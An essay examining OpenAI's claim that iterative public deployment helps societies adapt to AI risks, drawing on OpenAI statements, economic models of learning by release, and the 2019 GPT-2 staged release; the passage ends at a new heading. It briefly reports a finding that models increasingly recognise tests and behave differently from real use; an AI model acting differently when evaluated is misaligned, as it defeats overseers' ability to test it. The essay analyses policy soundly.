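# Does iterative public deployment help societies adapt to AI risks?

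## What the claim says and what would test it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive, stronger AI systems to the public and using the lessons of each to guide the next. Its most prominent advocate is OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI argues, in part, that gradual release gives schools, courts, banks, legislatures and ordinary users time to adjust to each system, so they will cope better with the more capable ones that come later. If that is right, early release is itself a safety measure, but if not, it brings the harm forward without leaving anyone better prepared.

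Iterative deployment is easy to confuse with two related practices. In a staged release, a developer releases one system in steps, by model size or user group. In a restricted release, a developer gives a system to chosen users, such as security teams or testers, before or instead of releasing it to the public. Companies mix all three, but only iterative deployment depends on the general public using the system. A restricted release that helps defenders is therefore not evidence for iterative deployment, and may even be evidence against it, since the defenders prepared without public exposure.

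### OpenAI's wording, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI traces the strategy to GPT-2, a language model that it at first held back in 2019. It gave the argument its standard form in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand what is happening, experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". It argued against relying on planning alone, on the grounds that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. It said that deploying weaker versions first would reduce the number of situations in which the world has only "one shot to get it right".

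In the same statement, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. It named three harms that could shift the balance (help to malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race) but set no threshold for any of them.

In March 2025 OpenAI tied the argument to a theory of how AI progresses. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, a developer who expects one sudden jump to AGI can only practise for it by treating weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A developer who expects continuous improvement can learn about each system from the one before, so on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". That doesn't follow if progress is continuous but too fast, with each small step arriving before anyone has dealt with the last. OpenAI also listed forms of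 restricted release it might use if a model's risks became unacceptable: deploying it in constrained environments, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing only the tools that the AI had developed. The company has therefore not held that public release suits every system.

By the end of that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was treating the matter as settled. He wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the strategy had been "quite controversial at the time" but was now "the industry standard". He also wrote that the world had done a good job so far of mitigating the downsides, but he didn't say how he judged this.

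In 2026, "resilience" became the central term. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, described OpenAI's work with governments and others on new risks as "an expansion of our long-held strategy of iterative deployment". He called the old fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but he also said that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that he could imagine periods of trading some user empowerment for more resilience. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defined AI resilience as the organisations, systems and individuals that help a society anticipate, withstand, adapt to and recover from disruption by AI (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They also wanted an international body that could slow frontier development when needed so that resilience could keep pace, which concedes that releasing systems in steps does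 not reliably give society enough time.

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that by August 2026 the company had itself slowed some of its most advanced training runs to work on safeguards, paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. In September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" over the pace of AI and warned that systems would soon improve themselves without human intervention. Cawley (2026) used a blunter remark of his as a headline, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*. Pachocki was looking ahead, so the remark does not prove that earlier releases taught society nothing, but it is awkward for the claim that OpenAI's releases would prepare society.

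The latest statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), goes further still. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would also make progress past successive thresholds conditional on a demonstration of adequate safeguards. In a commentary of the same name, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) read the statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

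### Three claims in one

OpenAI's wording combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that the developer learns about its product because people use it in ways no tester thought of. The second is that institutions and the public adapt, so a given capability does less harm over time. The third is that society is then better prepared for the next, stronger system.

The claim that developers learn from deployment is the easiest to believe, and a company can document it from its own logs. But a company may learn to block a kind of request while the schools, banks and police who deal with the consequences change nothing. Institutions may also adapt and still be unprepared for what comes next. If a defence takes four years to build and a markedly stronger system comes out every year, the defence will be four generations behind when it is ready. Whether it still works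 then depends on its design. Calling customers back on a known number gives a bank some protection against a cloned voice of any quality, whereas training staff to listen for robotic intonation stops helping when the next model comes out. History can test the claims about adaptation and preparedness, which are the ones that would justify exposing the public.

Release gives society "time to adapt" only in the sense that people gain experience with one system before a stronger one arrives. To give people time to adapt to the first system itself, a developer would have to hold it back. The early experience is useful only if the weaker system gives a useful warning about the stronger one and its release does not speed up the stronger one's arrival. OpenAI named an unsafe race as a possible downside in 2023, and such a race would shorten the interval between systems that the argument relies on.

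### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definition of adaptation, which is reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while holding fixed the capability itself and how widely it has spread. The paper describes a chain from a system's development to its diffusion, its use, an initial harm and a wider impact. Measures that act on development or diffusion change the capability or who has it, so only measures that act on the later stages count as adaptation.

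The paper's running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person, to steal a company's secrets. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, which the paper calls avoidance. It can train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open the sensitive files, which is defence. Or it can plant false documents on its servers so that what the criminal steals is worth less, which is remedy.

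Staged release sits on the diffusion side of this scheme. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt, but the delay is not the adaptation. Somebody still has to use the time, and they describe how in a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Put the suitable responses in place and measure whether they work.

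They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep running this cycle. The broader sense, which OpenAI also uses, adds the capacity to resist, absorb and recover from shocks.

Public release helps with only some parts of the cycle. Information for the first step can come from sources that predate a system, such as reports of large training runs, and from pre-deployment tests, usage data and incidents. Only usage data and incidents require people to be using the system, and even a limited release produces some usage data. Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. At the other end of the cycle, societies are often slow to act on risks they already know about. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.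 Release can spread awareness quickly, but it does not supply budgets, competent agencies or international agreement.

Preparedness is harder to measure than to define. Testing the claim that each release leaves society better prepared requires a measure of preparedness before and after. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring countries on vulnerability (the background conditions that expose them to harm), coping capacity (the means to respond right after a shock) and adaptive capacity (the policies that reduce risk over the longer term). For cyber risk, the indicators might be a country's reliance on digital services, the rate at which organisations install security patches, and the future supply of trained specialists. They tried the framework on Australia but could not say whether its resilience was adequate, because they had no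 defined ideal and no comparable scores for other countries. Nobody had the measure needed to test the claim, even for a rich country with good statistics.

The broadest review of the evidence is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, resilience has a critical role in managing harm from AI, through stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new threats. The evidence is thin. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that global risk-management frameworks are immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues find that the harms from AI-assisted scams,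 fraud and intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether a defence has reduced these harms.

They also found that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. This strengthens OpenAI's case that laboratories cannot find everything. Another of their findings weakens that case. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, so they acted on laboratory results without waiting for an incident.

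### Fire, electricity and cars

With so little direct measurement, advocates argue from history. Wojciech Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and leads the resilience programme of its non-profit arm, the OpenAI Foundation. His essay *Resilience in the age of AI*, from around June 2026, points out that fire warmed people but also burned down their cities until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Electricity came to Manhattan in 1882 with Edison's Pearl Street Station, and fires, electrocutions and public panic followed. Insulation, circuit breakers, the National Electrical Code and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories helped, as did public investment in places that the market had not served. Altman and Pachocki add the example of cars, with their seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests.

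These examples do show that societies can learn to live with dangerous technology. They are weaker support for release as the means. Wide use supplied the accidents, and the accidents presumably supplied much of the motive, but the work fell to code-writers, testing laboratories and fire departments, and somebody had to pay for them. Zaremba says much the same: "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe." The Foundation's own spending points the same way, with more than $130 million in resilience grants close to final. (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, wrote of a $25 billion resilience bet, but Zaremba's footnote spreads that sum over resilience and life sciences together.)

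Pace is another problem. "Fire resilience took millennia. Electricity resilience took decades," Zaremba writes, and he wants the equivalent for AI within years. The dangers that electrical codes addressed were also fairly stable. A bare live wire was about as dangerous in 1910 as in 1885, but an AI system may gain a new capability while a committee is still drafting the rule for the old one. The best reply is that AI can speed up the defenders too. Altman wants models to help secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and Bernardi and colleagues also recommend defensive AI. The history of fire and electricity doesn't show whether that will be enough. Nor can a list of technologies that societies eventually learned to control show how often societies fail to control them.

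### Where the disagreement lies

OpenAI also has reasons to release AI that don't depend on adaptation. In October 2026, Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's agency, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026). He would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, though he made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. He also rejected the idea that one laboratory should hold the technology and share out the proceeds. OpenAI could therefore still favour release because of its views on who should hold power, even if the claim about adaptation proved wrong.

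Others favour resilience but don't base their case on any company's release schedule. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were, rather than as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. With Rishi Bommasani, they argue for building up society's defences. Bernardi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because the price of AI is falling. By the estimates they cite, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company was offering the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If capabilities spread whatever the leading developers do, society needs defences regardless. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that public release produces those defences.

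Critics of the bargain are also divided. Kurt Cobb, in Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026), argues that people should abandon any technology with a nonzero chance of destroying civilisation, whatever its benefits. He objects to building the systems at all, and evidence about spam filters will not persuade anyone who shares that view. An objection about consent applies more directly to release. A user can decline to open an account, but a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, or a pensioner who answers a call in a grandchild's cloned voice, never agreed to take part in society's learning. OpenAI's own principles call for key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by laboratories alone. Proof that release speeds up adaptation would not answer this objection, though it would bear on what the people harmed get in return.

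### The questions for each case

Eight cases, from bulk email in the 1990s to the vulnerability-finding models of 2026, allow some test of the claim. The same questions apply to all of them:

- How long was the adaptation lag, the time from first wide public exposure to a threat until a defence with a measured effect was in use? A new law or a product announcement does not stop the clock.
- Who built the defence? It might be the developer, a government, the people at risk, or an intermediary such as an email provider, phone carrier, bank or platform.
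- Who was left out of its protection?
- What harm came before it worked?
- Did the gain last, or did attackers and newer systems undo it?
- What would have happened without public release?

The hardest question is what would have happened without release, because nobody can observe that world. A defence that appears after a release might have been developed anyway, because laboratory tests prompted it or because a rival released a similar system a few months later. In the rival's case, one company's restraint would have changed little. The answer may also depend on whether "without release" means that one developer holds back or that all of them do. Another risk is crediting release with solving a problem it created. If a system creates a new kind of fraud and banks then learn to stop it, they have lost money and gained nothing, unless the defence also works against something worse that was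 coming anyway.

AI use varies widely between countries, but comparing them would not easily isolate its effect on adaptation. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These countries also differ in wealth and institutional strength, and both scams and software patches cross borders. Gandhi and colleagues faced a similar problem on a smaller scale when they considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response. They dropped the definition because it was too hard to put into practice.

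The remaining evidence is circumstantial. It includes whether work on a defence began before or after the public had the system, and whether the people building the defence were reacting to real incidents or to test results. Cases in which defenders got access before the public are especially useful, because they come closest to showing what people can prepare without public use of the system.

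## Economic models of learning by release

Economists who have modelled the problem are also divided over how much people can learn about a risky technology without releasing it. Depending on their answer, they recommend adopting AI slowly, adopting it faster to expose its harms, or requiring developers to run a small trial before a decision on wide release.

### If time reveals the risk

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, the industries that have switched suffer damage, and some can't switch back. Schools, for example, may be unable to give up language models even if the models prove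 to harm learning.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society starts with some probability that a disaster is coming, and each year without one lowers that probability. They assume it falls at the same pace no matter how many industries have adopted the technology. Society therefore learns nothing extra by adopting early, and the best path is to start in the industries where the potential damage is small and expand gradually as confidence grows. In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the adopting industries can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability is about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's annual growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

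In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, but only if the potential damage is large compared with what the technology produces. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a fast-improving technology does more harm to an industry that cannot stop using it. Fast growth also puts more of the value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

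Private firms would adopt sooner than this, because they count only the damage they bear themselves. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, pervasive disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this by taxing each industry at its own rate or, where that is impractical, by barring the most dangerous industries from adopting until the risk has fallen.

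The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. They defend the assumption about learning as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also accept that early adoption might teach society about misuse or safe use, which could justify experiments in a few industries.

### If only use reveals the risk

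Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reverses the assumption. He distinguishes "lab learning", in which harms can be discovered without adoption, from "learning by doing", in which they can be discovered only through real use. His argument for learning by doing is that a laboratory can observe a direct effect but not how everybody adjusts to it. For example, generative AI may demotivate students by making them harder to assess, but over a longer period it may also give them personal tuition, and a short test cannot show the net effect. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess before deployment.

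The model has two periods and one planner, who decides how widely society adopts AI. In the 2024 conference version, which reaches the same broad conclusions as the journal article, it has five ingredients:

- x is the extent of adoption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
- b is the benefit per unit of adoption in each period.
- d is the damage per unit of adoption in each period if the AI is harmful. It is larger than b, so nobody would knowingly adopt harmful AI.
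- µ is the planner's initial probability that the AI is harmful.
- δ is the weight on the second period, slightly below 1 because later benefits count for less.

The planner first chooses x. If the AI is harmful, the planner sees evidence of harm with probability x, so full release always exposes a harmful system and release at a quarter of full scale exposes it one time in four. Harmless AI never sets off a false alarm. If no harm appears, the planner revises the probability of harm by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, to

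µ(1 − x) / [µ(1 − x) + (1 − µ)].

The planner then chooses how much AI to use in the second period, and goes ahead only if b exceeds the revised probability times d.

With b = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.9 and µ = 0.45, a full release without learning is worth 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35 in each period, so the planner would not release. Learning can change that decision if the planner can withdraw the AI. The first period still loses 0.35 on average, but the planner then knows whether the AI is harmful. If it is harmless, which has a 55% chance, it produces a benefit of 1 afterwards, and that prospect is worth 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 today. If it is harmful, which has a 45% chance, the planner withdraws it and gets nothing. The total is −0.35 + 0.495 = 0.145, so release is worthwhile even for a planner who expects it to do net harm at first.

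If nobody can reverse the release, the planner still finds out whether the AI is harmful but can't act on the knowledge. The expected loss of 0.35 recurs in the second period, and full release is worth 1.9 × (−0.35) = −0.665. Partial releases do badly too:

| First-period release | Value if reversible | Value if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.088 | −0.166 |
| 50% | −0.085 | −0.288 |
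| 75% | +0.030 | −0.426 |
| 100% | +0.145 | −0.665 |

A quarter-scale release is not worthwhile, even when it is reversible, because its evidence is too weak to change the planner's decision. If no harm appears, the probability of harm falls from 45% to 38%, but the planner needs it to be below a third before continuing. If no harm appears after a half-scale release, the probability falls to 29%, which is low enough to continue, but the chance of having missed a real harm is still too high to justify the release. Release becomes worthwhile only above about 68% of full scale.

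With these values for b, d and δ, a full reversible release gives a net benefit when µ is below 0.487. The general formula for this limit is (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). The conference version has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.905. This is evidently an error, since the model's payoffs give a loss of 1.61 at µ = 0.9.

A partial release can be worthwhile even when it is irreversible. The possibility of learning leads a mildly pessimistic planner to release more and an optimistic one to release less. At µ = 0.35, just above the point where the planner would refuse without learning, an irreversible release at about 46% of full scale is worth +0.09. At µ = 0.3, a planner who would otherwise release fully does better to stop at about 59% and wait for evidence.

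Whether release is better than laboratory testing depends on how good the tests are. Suppose the planner of the main example (µ = 0.45) waits one period while a laboratory looks for harm, then releases only if it finds none. If the laboratory would catch a harmful system more than about 57% of the time, waiting is better than a full public release, even a reversible one. Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly recognise tests, which weakens the case for laboratory testing. But how well tests work surely differs by type of harm, and a developer can't assume that testing is useless for all harms because it is useless for some.

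Gans also points out that his single planner stands in for many governments, which can learn from adoption elsewhere. Each government then has a reason to let others go first. The same is true of AI companies. If one releases a system, its rivals and their governments get much of the evidence without taking part, and they learn less from a second release of something similar.

### If a small trial is enough

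*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also models society as learning from real users, but assumes that society learns most from the first ones. In the model, the chance of getting useful information rises steeply with the first participants and then flattens out, reaching certainty at a number of participants that may be far smaller than the population. If immediate wide release looks too risky, some limited test is always worth running, ignoring the fixed cost of setting one up.

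This assumption greatly affects the worked example. Suppose a trial at 5% of full scale would expose a harmful system 90% of the time. The trial would be worth about +0.40, against +0.145 for full release. Even if the people in the trial could never give the system up, it would be worth about +0.36, because only they would be stuck with the harm. Much of the advantage of full release in Gans's model therefore comes from assuming that evidence grows only in proportion to scale. Gans himself has called for small experiments, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), arguing that they can identify harms while the damage can still be limited.

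Either assumption can be right, depending on the harm. A few hundred testers can probably find out whether a model writes working attack software, but they are much less likely to discover how homework changes when every student in the country has a chatbot.

The model is also distinctive in assuming that developers are more optimistic than society about harm. Guerreiro and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which Altman said that the only way to address AI's risks was "to ship product and learn". They also assume that developers bear little of the harm. Either assumption alone is enough to distort the decision to release. In the worked example, a company that accepts the 45% probability of harm but bears only half of the damage expects to gain 0.325 from a full release in the first period. A company that bears all of the damage but estimates the probability at 20% expects to gain 0.4.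 Society's expected loss is 0.35 in both cases.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would correct the first company's incentive but not the second's, because a developer who expects to cause little harm also expects to pay little. Limited liability also weakens this approach, since a company can't pay for damage beyond its means. A regulator could instead charge developers in advance for expected harm, but the right charge would depend on each developer's beliefs, which the regulator can't observe and developers have reason to misreport.

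Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour direct control over the number of users. If uncertainty about the harm is low, the regulator allows immediate release. If it is high, the regulator caps the number of test users, reviews the results, and then either approves wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar schemes, known as sandboxes, since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a limited test of the kind they favour.

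Their model thus supports learning from use but gives only qualified support to iterative deployment. A developer may learn from a few real users, but someone less optimistic than the developer decides whether to extend the release to everyone.

### Finding a harm and defending against it

OpenAI claims that exposure makes society better at coping. Such adaptation would lower d at the same level of use, but d is constant in Gans's basic model. The planner instead learns from release whether the AI is harmful and, if it is, uses less of it. The model therefore shows the value of discovering a harm, but not the value of learning to live with it.

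Gans discusses ways to lower d, including cybersecurity, social security for displaced workers, and an archive with tamper-proof time stamps to protect the historical record from forgery. But governments would fund these measures deliberately; they don't result from release. Such measures make release safer, but they also reduce the value of learning from it. If they cut d from 3 to 2 in the worked example, the first-period result changes from a loss of 0.35 to a gain of 0.10, while the value of finding out the truth for the second period falls from 0.495 to 0.405.

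A simple extension shows roughly how much adaptation OpenAI's argument needs. If an irreversible full release prompts society to build a defence that works by the second period, that defence must cut d from 3 to about 1.36, or by 55%, for the release to break even. If the defence takes longer than one period, the early losses accumulate before it has any effect.

The other two models also leave out this effect. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, potential damage rises as the technology improves, and exposure doesn't make anyone better at containing that damage. They note, however, that faster adoption could become optimal if regulation or something else prevented misuse. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a test provides more information about the size of the harm but doesn't reduce it. None of the three models includes a series of separate systems in which a defence against one helps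 with the next, so they can't be used to judge whether living with one chatbot prepares a school for its successor.

In both Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's, harm is judged less likely if none has appeared. That inference is reasonable for harms that show up quickly and get reported, but dangerous for rare and extreme ones. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, gives the examples of an engineered pandemic and a market crash caused by new financial instruments, where people grow more optimistic that the technology is safe because no disaster has happened. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid part of this problem. In their model, a test that yields no information leaves beliefs unchanged, some uncertainty remains even after an informative test, and long-run harm can differ from what the test period showed.

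Once the harm is noticed, somebody has to withdraw the product. In the worked example, full release is worthwhile only if the chance that someone both notices a harmful system and withdraws it is at least 82%. A company that bears a quarter of the damage would have no financial reason to withdraw it, because it would still gain 1 and lose 0.75 in each period after everyone knew about the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms bear enough of the damage to switch back whenever they can, but that they may be unable to. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a regulator can withdraw the system, but only if release is reversible. They model irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so a test has no value and the regulator either allows or forbids the system at the start.

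Release is hardest to reverse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that releasing one creates permanent and widely distributed access to its capabilities. A developer cannot limit a trial to 5% of users if any of them can pass the whole model on, as happened with an image generator whose leaked weights were later used to make sexual deepfakes. Withdrawing a hosted chatbot is technically easy, but by then customers may depend on it and rivals may be selling a substitute.

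Some newer models do give defences a role. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by doing with learning by waiting. They recommend a cap on how far a technology can expand in each period, which, unlike a fixed pause, is revised as evidence comes in. They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. In an extension, they let institutions and technical fixes make a harmful technology safe over time, and assume that wide use does not speed this up and may slow it down. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI systems that both attackers and defenders can use, including the time it takes to patch vulnerable computers. In this model, giving defenders the system first leaves attackers a generation behind while the patching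 goes on.

In both models, defenders benefit from more time before wide use. OpenAI's argument holds only if wide use speeds up defenders' work enough to make up for the lost time. Koh and Sanguanmoo offer no measurements to support their assumption that scale makes harms harder to fix, and OpenAI has offered little support for the opposite view beyond the histories of electricity and the car.

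## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI first tried to give others time to prepare for a new model in 2019, when it released the language model GPT-2 in stages. The company had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue almost any opening passage for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that a good sample usually took a few tries, that about half of the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

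OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and automate spam. On 14 February it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but it expected the decision to limit how many would do so at first and to give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. The extra time was therefore mainly for researchers. OpenAI wrote that the public "will need to become more skeptical of text they find online", but it didn't say how that would happen.

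In May OpenAI turned this one-off decision into a staged release. The stated purpose was now wider: to give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate the impact of each stage. There were four stages in all, with size measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. (OpenAI's early posts give the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

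| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large sets of sample texts from all four sizes, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector, and a document describing the model's known biases |

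The staged release differed from iterative deployment as OpenAI now practises it, because the strongest model already existed at the start. OpenAI and its chosen partners could study the full GPT-2 while the public had only the weaker versions, so anyone preparing for its release could find out what to expect. But OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was public, as with any open-weight model. It could only withhold the next one, and it said in August that evidence of misuse might lead it to do so.

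### What OpenAI and its partners found

Four universities and institutes studied the models under agreements with OpenAI. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether GPT-2's text became harder to detect after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts). Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies investigated the feared misuses directly.

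OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group surveyed by Cornell researchers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. For the final release, Cornell compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) summarises a later version of this research, in which readers rated GPT-2's stories at least as credible as human-written ones.

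OpenAI's reasoning from the small last step is sensible only for judging what one more release adds. It compares each model with the one the public already has, so every release makes the next one look less dangerous. A developer could move from a harmless model to a harmful one by steps that each seem too small to matter. The total rise over the three sizes was 0.84 points, more than four times the final step.

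Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology. Detection methods had low accuracy on this text, but they could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating it.

OpenAI watched for misuse of GPT-2 during the staged release. It found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

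The Cornell and Middlebury studies produced the most informative results of the nine months, and neither required public access to the model. They are examples of lab learning under a restricted release. The public versions mostly added evidence of benefits, such as a tool that completes programmers' code, along with research by people who had no agreement with OpenAI.

### What a 95% detector can do

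The detector that OpenAI released in November recognised about 95% of the text that the full model produced. OpenAI thought this was too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. In August, it had estimated that a deployed system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It would need to be this accurate because people wrote most of the text online, so even a small error rate on human writing would produce many false alarms.

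Suppose that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human-written texts, and that a website receives 100,000 comments, 1,000 of them written by GPT-2. The detector catches 950 of those, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine comments. Only 16% of the flagged comments are fake, so deleting every flagged comment would remove about five genuine comments for each fake one.

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate and on how much of the text is fake. With the detection rate fixed at 95%, the share of flagged texts that are really machine-written is:

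| Machine-written share of all texts | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A detector like this is therefore poor at judging individual texts but useful for noticing a large volume of fake ones. It would flag 5% of comments on a site with no fakes and 50% on a site where half were fake, a difference any administrator would notice. That fits Middlebury's finding that weak detection can still justify suspicion of an organised campaign. The detector is much less useful to a teacher judging one essay. A student who honestly wrote 20 essays would have a 64% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors were independent. Schools had no good answer to this problem when ChatGPT arrived three years later.

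The detector's accuracy in real use would probably be below 95%. OpenAI found that accuracy depended heavily on the method used to sample text from the model, and that fine-tuning the model lowered it. An attacker could change the sampling method, fine-tune the model, and test texts against the published detector until one passed. Larger models' outputs were also harder to classify, so OpenAI expected the detector, the main technical defence to come out of the GPT-2 release, to work less well on GPT-2's successors. It recommended combining the detector with human judgment, public education and metadata. Metadata, such as which account posted a text and when, does not become less useful merely because generated prose improves.

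### The copy from Brown University

OpenAI soon lost control of the schedule. Before the end of August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* reports that the two had no prior experience in language modelling and estimates the computing cost at about $50,000. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's makers had also held back its larger versions, but their code still helped others build a model that large. The Brown model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets the students tested.

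The adaptation buffer, the time between a capability appearing in a leading system and becoming available to almost anyone, was thus about six months, not the nine that OpenAI's schedule implies. It could easily have been shorter. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 but chosen not to publish. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024, training a model of this class from scratch cost around $20.

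Cohen also argued that the delay was harmful. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen called models like GPT-2 the best available tools for identifying the text they generate, and said that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI partly agreed, giving detection as a reason for publishing the full model in November.

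But from May, detection researchers had about 250,000 sample texts for each model size and sampling setting, including the unreleased full model. OpenAI also built a detector by training RoBERTa, a different language model, on GPT-2's outputs, so a detector did not have to be a copy of the generator. Cohen's argument is stronger for the harder problem of an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Nobody can study that from a fixed set of samples, and during the delay only OpenAI's partners could study it on the full-size model. Perhaps having more partners would have solved most of this without a public release. The Brown team say they contacted OpenAI several times to clarify technical details, without success.

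OpenAI did change how other researchers thought about publishing. Grover's developers and the AI company Hugging Face adopted similar staged approaches, and AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. The Partnership on AI, an industry and research body, began a project on publication norms. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Not everyone followed the norm even in its first year, and by November other groups had released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

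### Whether anyone else adapted

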